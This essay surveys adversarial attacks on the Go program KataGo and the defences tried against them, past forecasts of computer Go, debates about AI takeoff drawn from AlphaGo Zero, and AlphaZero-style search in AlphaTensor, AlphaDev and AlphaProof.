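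Leela Chess Zero has similar trouble in chess endgames, where tables list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. Husna and Müller describe earlier tests in which more training and deeper search both produced more correct moves, but a small search sometimes replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one. They also note that when researchers solved Awari, another name for Oware, two top programs reputed to play nearly perfectly turned out to choose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

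### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The best-known attack on a Go program comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in which researchers from MIT, Berkeley, FAR AI and elsewhere trained an adversary against KataGo. They kept AlphaZero's training loop but changed four things:

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself.
2. It learns only from its own turns, since its job is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
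3. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent thinks as the adversary does.
4. It starts from random play against an early KataGo checkpoint without search. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later checkpoints and then to longer searches, up to 131,072 visits a move.

For this the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but they did not use its weights.

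The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, hopeless stones are not removed before scoring. The adversary secured a corner, left stray stones in KataGo's territory so that the territory would not count, and passed as soon as KataGo did. It beat KataGo's network, playing without search, in 99.9% of games. The researchers then gave KataGo a handwritten rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

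A second adversary, trained the same way against this protected KataGo, exposed a more serious weakness. A group's liberties are the empty points next to its stones, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large connected ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur would do without much thought. Instead it plays elsewhere, often estimating its winning chance at above 99% until one move before the ring is captured.

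The adversary searched 600 visits a move in these games against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the attack clearly still works at both settings.

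Amateurs easily beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo don't come from general skill at Go. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, a non-transitive cycle of the kind that self-play can fail to remove. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help it, which suggests that it wins by exploiting one weakness rather than by looking further ahead.

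### Other programs and human attackers

The same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These scores are low, but the adversary had never trained against either program, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs. In the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack, one of the researchers notes that a human who scored 3.5% against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world, whereas this adversary loses to weak amateurs. It beat both programs with the ring, so they evidently share the flaw.

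People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 search visits per move. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs, including Tencent's FineArt. These wins suggest that the adversary had found a general strategy simple enough for people to learn, rather than just a lucky sequence of moves.

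### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. Several of these researchers had worked on the original attack.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's practice games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, have started from handmade positions with a ring on the board. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits a move. After the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

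In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In each round it learned to beat that adversary and could still beat the earlier ones, but the next adversary usually found another kind of ring. The training also weakened KataGo at ordinary Go. The final defended network lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

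For the third defense, researchers trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so it might have been better at detecting large rings of stones.

| Defence | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
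| Handmade positions (May 2024 network) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Handmade positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer looks expensive only because the program itself had little training. The adversary was a retrained copy of the original one, and the retraining took less computation than the transformer program had. (The 10% in the first row is a revised estimate. The original researchers had put it at 14%.)

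One adversary that did not use a ring beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo seems to play as if it could capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, and a group that had looked dead survives.

Training KataGo to defend against any one attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if somebody finds a way to produce them with less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, though nobody has shown that this would protect a top Go program.

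As of December 2026, the May 2024 network appears to be the latest version of KataGo tested in a published attack study. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) lists experimental support for training transformers in May, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released significantly stronger transformer networks. Greater strength did not protect earlier versions, so the new networks may well have the same weakness, but this needs testing.

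### Why the ring works

Wu gave an explanation in the discussion of the 2023 blog post. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain of stones, the network could learn to have each stone add its own liberties to the total it receives from one side and pass the sum to the other. This gives the right answer for a chain with two ends. In a ring, the totals can travel all the way round, and the network can count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties might then appear to have eight, and so not to need immediate defence.

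The evidence for this explanation is indirect but quite good. Editing a position so that the ring no longer closes generally removes KataGo's misjudgement, even when the small group inside is still surrounded. The original researchers also compared the network's activations for a ring and for a position that differed by one stone. The activations were similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed mostly those same channels. Nobody has yet traced the faulty count itself, and Wu put the chance that the explanation is broadly right at over 70%.

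The method of counting almost never fails. Wu estimates that large rings in danger come up naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a network that learned the correct method would gain next to nothing in self-play. The correct method is also harder, because the network has to keep track of which liberties it has already counted.

The transformer results make it hard to blame convolution alone. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only itself has no opponent with an incentive to build rings. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that complicates both explanations. They trained two Go networks on a million human games, with no self-play. On positions from 24 of the adversary's games, the purely convolutional network was vulnerable to the attack 70%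 of the time, compared with 24% for a network that mixed convolution with transformer layers. The mixed network was also better at recognising ladders, at 80% compared with 59%.

So architecture seems to affect how bad the problem is, although Ju and colleagues tested a fixed set of positions and did not train a new adversary against their network. Their convolutional network also had the weakness, even though it was trained without self-play. The common factor is probably that dangerous rings are rare in both human games and self-play.

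Rarity can't be the full explanation either, because both kinds of adversarial training supplied plenty of rings and KataGo still lost to attacks that used new ones. To a human, the differences between these rings are minor. A beginner who understands that a ring's stones are short of liberties can apply the idea to a ring of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned corrections for the rings it was shown, and its general estimate of whether a group is safe may still be only roughly right.

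### What more search can repair

More search helps only if it reaches the refutation. In the two-stone gift, the punishment follows within a few moves, so search finds it easily and the attack becomes much weaker as KataGo searches more. The win rate of one of the ring attacks on the nine-round network also fell quickly, from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

The original ring attack is much harder to counter with more search. Increasing the visits from 4,096 to 10 million, a factor of about 2,400, lowered the adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points. The deciding mistake can come long before the capture. Until the search gets near the capture, every position it reaches is evaluated with the same error, and the prior gives little weight to the moves that would save the ring.

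Search became more useful once the network had learned something about rings. Raising the search of KataGo's December 2023 network from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut one adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%. The comparison with the 2022 network is rough because the adversaries differ, but it makes sense that search would help more when the network correctly evaluates at least some of the positions the search reaches.

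### Whether to call these programs superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program can't be superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. A commenter objected that the humans were carrying out a strategy found by another program, and that finding it took 7–14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The commenter added that someone with unlimited access to a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen might find a way to beat Carlsen too, and that it would be debatable who had really won.

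The blogger answered that chess players routinely prepare with computers and their wins still count, because what matters is who knows more at the board. A person can also learn the attack and apply it in new positions, unlike a long list of memorised moves. The same commenter had at first thought the weakness might be peculiar to KataGo, but withdrew this after seeing the evidence from other programs.

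Much of the disagreement is about whether "superhuman" refers to usual or worst-case performance. Even the researchers use the word loosely. Their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the transformer program as "just shy of superhuman", while *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the same work, says they trained it to superhuman levels.

Tseng and colleagues offer a more exact standard for the worst case. They call a program "human-robust" if there is never a moment when an ordinarily skilled person could take over and, without hindsight, consistently and deliberately do much better. All the Go programs they tested fail this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring. It still seems reasonable to call KataGo superhuman at ordinary Go, as long as nobody takes this to mean that it understands every position better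 than a person does.

KataGo's lead at ordinary Go may also be smaller than many people assume. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin received a handicap because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report on the deciding game, states that Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 18.5 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won that game by 11.5 points in what was mainly a quiet contest over territory. Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap, but two stones were enough to close it under those conditions.

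## Forecasts, expert reactions and what human players learned

Many predictions about computer Go have dates, which helps in judging whether an ability was unpredicted. The Deccan Herald recalled one from 1997, and the Taipei Times (2006) quoted another. David Levy, a chess master who had made several successful bets and forecasts about computer chess, admitted to a bad one about Go in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Brundage (2016) discussed the other predictions in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, just before the match.

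| Made in | Forecaster | When a program would match the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | In a hundred years, maybe longer |
| Mid-1990s to 2016 | David Levy | About 2035 |
| 2006 | Bob Myers, who ran a Go website | 22nd century, using chess methods |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, designer of the Go program Crazy Stone | About 2024 |
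| 2015 | Michael Bowling, poker AI researcher | 2020 at the latest |

AlphaGo won in March 2016. Bowling's forecast was right, and Yamashita's, which simply extended the trend in program strength, was off by one year. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the win came a decade earlier than "many experts" thought possible. That matches the forecasts of Coulom and Levy, but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion and had disputed Coulom's pessimism before the result was known.

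Myers was pessimistic because he estimated that judging a Go position took at least 100 times as long as judging a chess position, with four times as many moves to consider at every turn. A chess-style search would therefore need about 10^27 times more computing power. (The newspaper printed 1,027, but only 10^27 fits the rest of the calculation.) That is 90 doublings, or 135 years if power doubles every 18 months. Levy was pessimistic because strong players talk about good "shape" but can't explain it, so programmers couldn't write it into a program. Both were largely right about the methods they had in mind, but they wrongly assumed that a program would have to use them. A program could learn to judge positions without anybody explaining shape to it.

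Hopeful experts also misjudged the method. In *Go-bot, Go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected programs to reach the top eventually but gave no date. They thought the best approach was to play random games to the end instead of evaluating positions, with a little Go knowledge added. They also wrote that learning by self-play had not proved effective for programs given only the rules of an arbitrary game. Three years later, AlphaGo Zero learned Go effectively by self-play, given only the rules.

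After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, forecasts still differed on whether it would beat Lee. David Fotland, who had written a leading Go program, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, but he and Schaeffer expected Lee to win. Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against its hardware and extended the line from 2 seconds a move to about 5 minutes. The extended line reached roughly Lee's level, and he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

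### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects public games between leading programs and people of known rank. Many were handicap games, and the site treats a handicap of n stones as worth n - ½ amateur ranks. In 1997, the program Handtalk won two of three games against trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap, which puts it at about 6 kyu, an ordinary club player. By 2014, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with four stones. On the same scale it was 3½ ranks behind the professional and about 10½ ahead of Handtalk.

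Programs had thus gained roughly 0.6 of a rank a year. At that rate they would have closed the remaining gap around 2020, so AlphaGo was perhaps four years early. This estimate is crude because it rests on two matches, and the hardware in the site's records ranges from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. Progress was also uneven. Extra computing power did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new form of tree search could use it.

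The change looked so sudden because professionals are close together in strength. On the site's scale, the whole professional range, from the lowest rank to the highest, spans less than three amateur ranks. A program improving at the old rate would have crossed it in a little over four years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took much longer, about 30 years, to get from beginner to superhuman level, which they reached in 2017.

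Brundage's case against a sharp break was mainly about resources. AlphaGo with one graphics processor was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. With 280 graphics processors and many more CPUs, the same algorithm's rating rose from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its competing program, which had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, likewise noted that AlphaGo used much more hardware and data than its predecessors.

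Hardware accounts for a good part of AlphaGo's jump in 2016, but the 2017 jump owed a lot to a better training loop. AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version that played Lee Sedol, yet it ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised processors. Brundage had said in advance that success with self-play alone would be more impressive and should raise people's opinion of the methods.

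Yudkowsky draws a different lesson. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in performance even though it contained little new technology compared with earlier AI. This is compatible with most of what Brundage says, because techniques can accumulate gradually while results jump, especially when a large company suddenly takes an interest.

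### Predicting strength and predicting strategy

All the forecasts in the table are about how strong a program would be, not which openings it would prefer or what kinds of sacrifice it would make. The few predictions about what a program would learn, and when, did poorly. AlphaGo Zero's designers wrongly expected it to learn ladders early, and Tian and colleagues found only weak support for their prediction that ELF OpenGo would learn the end of the game first.

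After AlphaGo's second win against Lee, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* how its games looked even to human players, yet it won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the piece.

Foreseeing a program's strength still doesn't make its moves predictable, as Shin Jin-seo found in the July 2026 handicap match against KataGo. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin trains with AI for more than ten hours a day and plays its recommended move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. The third move of the opening game still took Shin completely by surprise. Shin, who lost the game, said afterwards that the move had made all the preparation useless and prompted thoughts of asking for a restart.

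### Move 37

The most famous surprise came in the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing Black, played a shoulder hit, putting a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. By conventional standards the move gave up too much, because it let White take solid territory along the edge in return for Black's influence towards the centre.

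*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play AlphaGo's move. DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and found that it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and went on to lose.

AlphaGo's priors came from a network trained to predict human moves, so the 1 in 10,000 was most likely the move's prior. The search formula lets good values outweigh a low prior, but only if the search tries the move. If all moves looked equally good, this one would get its first visit after about 10,000 simulations, which AlphaGo Zero could run in 2.5 seconds. The search could then choose it if the positions that followed kept scoring better than those after other moves.

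That is how AlphaGo could choose *any* move that humans would almost never play. Explaining this particular choice would require the values and visit counts from the search, and even those wouldn't show which features of the position affected the value network's evaluation.

Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, and that this move had changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Whatever one means by creativity, AlphaGo used probability calculation for this move as for all the others, so Lee's surprise was not evidence of a second mechanism. Dean agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

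The experts' surprise shows that the move was far from normal human practice. Such a move could come from a deep search, a value network that judged influence better than people do, or a mistake. The prior of 1 in 10,000 doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a terrible move would also have a tiny prior. Two games later, according to Yangcheng Evening News, Lee's 78th move lay outside AlphaGo's calculations, and the program then made a string of elementary errors and resigned.

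### What professionals learned from the programs

If moves like this contain ideas rather than just the result of a very long calculation, people should be able to learn from them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much lower the chance of winning was after each move than after the program's own choice, and rated decisions with smaller losses as better. They counted a move as novel if it had not appeared before in the same situation.

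Professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played novel moves more often, and more of those moves were good. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged professionals to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, disagrees in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thinks the same data suggest that Go programs have had a minimal effect on human performance. The measure of move quality can't separate understanding from recall. A professional who has memorised 30 opening moves from a program will score well on them without judging unfamiliar positions any better. The measure also uses a program to grade players who now study similar programs, so copying raises the score. It is still a reasonable measure, because the program is the better judge in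 most positions, but comparing moves from the middle of the game, where preparation has run out, would be a stricter test.

The timing of the improvement is another clue to its cause. In an essay on the improvement, Henrik Karlsson cites an argument by Shin, Kim and Kim that the open-source program Leela Zero helped because, unlike with AlphaGo, players could see the reasoning behind a move. They could also check what would happen if they replied differently. If this is right, players learned more from a program they could use at home than from AlphaGo's published games. Karlsson doubts that cheating explains the trend, since the games come from tournaments played in person.

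Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at the kind of position that professionals reach. They treat each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network, and give the link between points i and j the strength

w(i,j) = F(d) · |average of Δᵢ · Δⱼ| · √(Eᵢ · Eⱼ) / 19.

Δᵢ is the change in KataGo's estimate of who will own the points around i when the player to move puts a stone somewhere at random. The link between i and j is strong if their estimates tend to change together or in opposite directions. F weakens the link as the distance d grows, and E depends on the number of liberties or the size of the area. The researchers then calculate the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they call tension. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another. To compare periods, they average tension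 across games at each move and add up the averages for the first 200 moves.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, it has been close to the tension in Leela Zero's games. Higher tension does not in itself mean better play, because random games have the most tension for most of their length, and beginners' games have more than masters'. Professionals' tension seems to come from coordination across the board, while beginners' tension comes from local fights.

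This timeline doesn't fully support the paper's title. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise after 2008 coincides with the first programs to use MCTS. But the best of those programs still needed a four-stone handicap against a top professional in 2014, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. Something else probably started the increase, even if AlphaGo strengthened it. People also seem to find these positions hard, since their error rate rises through the late middlegame as fights accumulate.

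In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas directly to human players. They looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines its search chose from those it rejected. They kept as concepts only the patterns that were rare in human games and that they could teach to another network. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new puzzles.

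All four grandmasters did better on the second set of puzzles. This suggests that AlphaZero's network contains chess ideas that are both unfamiliar and learnable, which McGrath and colleagues' probes for known concepts could not have shown. But with only four players, practice, luck or slightly easier puzzles could account for much of the gain. Ruling those out would require many more players and a comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. A grandmaster who studies the examples may also learn a useful idea that differs slightly from the one in the network.

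### Lessons drawn from AlphaGo Zero in 2017

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 how quickly AI would overtake people. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, Hanson expected gradual progress over decades as many people improved many technologies. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, an outcome they called "foom".

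Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the new program as evidence for his side. His argument has three main premises:

- AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better for it, so accumulated knowledge is a poor barrier to rapid progress.
- It was simple and came from one laboratory, without components from a whole economy of specialised companies.
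- Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to being far superhuman in two years, without any AI redesigning itself.

The first premise holds for playing strength but less well for reliability, since KataGo's developer had to add handmade positions to correct its failure to recognize rings. The second is true only for a short time. A simple method can give one laboratory a sudden lead, but it is also easy to copy. Volunteers and Facebook soon built programs of the same type as DeepMind's, and KataGo later needed far less computation. The third exaggerates the jump, because the best programs were only 3½ amateur ranks behind a top professional in 2014.

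Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple tools on narrow tasks. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, so he thought a system able to do most of the work in the economy would need to be very complex. He therefore considered one success in Go little evidence either way. He had argued earlier, in *How Different AGI Software*, that large single innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones.

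He was right that Go alone couldn't settle the question. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson's view suggested a better test, which was whether AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models have since gone a long way towards passing it. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design and a lot of computation beat more specialised methods. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too slow. But no single system has moved far ahead of the rest of the world, so the evidence since 2017 supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity more than his view on foom.

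Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, focused on the training loop, which he interpreted as capability amplification. In this process, many calls to a weak policy produce a better decision, which the policy then learns to make directly. Outside Go, the weak policy might answer questions, and amplification might split a hard question into easier ones.

Christiano hoped this could help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward that captures those intentions, and nobody knows how to write one. If each round of amplification made the system more capable while keeping its aims intact, repeating it could produce a powerful system with good aims. He did not think tree search would do this for a simple goal in the real world, but thought letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might.

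The argument holds only if both halves of the loop preserve those aims. One commenter on the post calls safe training the hardest part, because a network can imitate good decisions on its training examples and still behave differently in other cases. Another points out that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which provides a check on the program's estimates, while a chain of answers to questions may have no such check.

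Experience with Go programs supports both objections. The loop depends on real game results, and even with those results, self-play did not correct KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Language models now benefit from thinking longer, but much of their training for it rewards answers that a computer can check. Intentions have no final score, so Christiano's hope remains largely untested for them.

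## Results outside board games

Go has several features that suit the training loop and that most tasks lack. The search needs a way to predict what each move leads to, such as exact rules, a good simulator or a learned model like MuZero's. Training needs a final result that can be checked reliably, because the network learns its values from it. And a search of a few hundred simulations works only if it tries a good move, so there must be few moves or a policy that narrows them down well.

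Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength, so even a beginner wins about half its games and always has something to learn from. A program that solves problems has no opponent, and if every problem is too hard for it, it has no successes to imitate.

Between 2022 and 2024, Google DeepMind announced three systems that built on AlphaZero and met these conditions in mathematics and programming. AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), AlphaDev for shorter sorting programs, and AlphaProof for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The table also includes ordinary written reasoning for contrast.

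| Case | One move | What computes the next position | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | One multiplication | Exact arithmetic | Nothing remains to be computed |
| AlphaDev | One processor instruction | Running the unfinished program | Correct output on test inputs, then length or speed |
| AlphaProof | One proof step | Lean | Lean accepts the whole proof |
| Written reasoning | A token or a sentence | The text simply gets longer | The final answer, if anyone knows it |

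### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

The schoolbook way of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969, and using that method twice over handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the hunt for such recipes into a game for one player. The position is a three-dimensional table of numbers, S, which records the products that the recipe still has to produce. On each turn the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the game subtracts their combined product:

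S_new = S_old - u ⊗ v ⊗ w,

where the entry of u ⊗ v ⊗ w at place (i, j, k) is uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ. Each turn stands for one multiplication and costs one point. A player who reaches a table of zeros has found a correct recipe with as many multiplications as there were turns.

Most versions of the game allow more than 10^12 moves, so AlphaTensor searches only a sample that the network proposes. It found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76. AlphaTensor learned both from its own games and from puzzles with known solutions, which Fawzi and colleagues made by multiplying random lists together. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone.

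Other methods soon improved on some of these results. Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's 96 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 to 95. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Strassen's algorithm needs 49, which AlphaTensor had not improved on for complex matrices.

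AlphaDev built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that it sorted three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, where the best human versions needed 18 and 46. For four numbers, it only matched the human instruction count. One of its savings was to compute the smaller of A and B where the human routine computes the smallest of A, B and C. This is enough because an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C.

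The routines went into a standard C++ library with several million users. A few weeks after the paper came out, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers. So AlphaZero's loop can find things that experts missed for decades, if a machine can score the result. But neither case shows that it was the best method.

### AlphaProof: proof steps as moves

Lean keeps track of goals, the statements that still have to be proved. A tactic is an instruction that works on a goal. For example, in a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one tactic might split the goal into a case for even n and a case for odd n. Lean computes both new goals exactly, and the proof is finished when no goals remain.

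AlphaProof treats proof states as positions and tactics as moves. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network suggests tactics and estimates the value of each state, and an adapted form of MCTS builds the tree. The main adaptation deals with tactics that leave several goals. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if *all* the goals it leaves are provable. In outline:

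value of a goal = the highest value among its tactics

value of a tactic = the lowest value among the goals it leaves

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a later prover with the same structure and notes that this structure makes proving a theorem equivalent to a two-player game. The prover picks the best tactic, and an imaginary opponent replies with the hardest remaining goal. AlphaProof's search therefore works on the goal with the worst value first, because if a proof needs both the odd and even cases of n and the odd case can't be proved, work on the even case is wasted.

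AlphaProof had no real opponent to provide a steady supply of suitable problems, so it needed a large collection of them. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says that a version of its Gemini language model translated about a million written problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and each proof it found became training data. A translation that changed a problem's meaning did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement, and Lean could still check the attempt correctly.

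For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training while it worked on them. Because a problem it couldn't solve gave it no proof to learn from, it generated variations of the problem, trained on the proofs it found for those, and returned to the original with a stronger network. The easier variations serve much the same purpose as practice games that start near the end.

The Harmonic Team tested a similar idea by retraining its prover on failed attempts at a problem and on the smaller results the prover had tried to prove along the way. The retrained prover then solved difficult problems that the original network had not solved with the same amount of search. The comparison doesn't include the computation used for retraining, so a much longer search with the original network might have done as well.

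### The 2024 Olympiad and what pretraining supplied

AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra and one in number theory. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

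AlphaProof also started with far more prior knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did. Its network was a language model that had been trained on text before it attempted any proofs. Some of the Olympiad problems ask for an unknown answer, such as all functions with a certain property, and a proof can't begin without a proposed answer. According to a passage of the AlphaProof paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), an online forum thread, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python and some handwritten examples. The right answer was among them for every problem that needed one.

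The starting policy, the translations and the guesses came from human text, and the system learned to complete long formal proofs through the loop of reinforcement learning and search. Nobody programmed that ability, but it is hard to say how much of it was new, because the starting network had probably been trained on a lot of mathematics.

The Harmonic Team's prover, Aristotle, is the clearest successor. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal level result, and Lean or a similar checker verified every solution. It too began with a pretrained language model and used expert iteration. It writes private reasoning before each tactic, and a separate process drafts a proof in English and breaks it into lemmas (smaller results that lead to the main one) for the search to prove.

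### Tree search with language models

A language model can also run a tree search over moves or over written reasoning. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tests two ways of doing this in chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. In external planning, an ordinary MCTS program calls the model, which supplies the next positions and their values in place of a game engine. In internal planning, the model writes out a search tree as text and then chooses a move. Both methods improved the model's play, and with external planning it reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions per move than a conventional engine does.

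This is good evidence that a language model can simulate a game accurately enough to search it. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because board games already meet all the conditions for the loop. The model had also learned its chess values from engine evaluations, so search contributed to its training as well as its play.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that training with MCTS had not worked well. Its researchers had divided answers into parts, let the model explore them with MCTS guided by a value model, and trained on the results.

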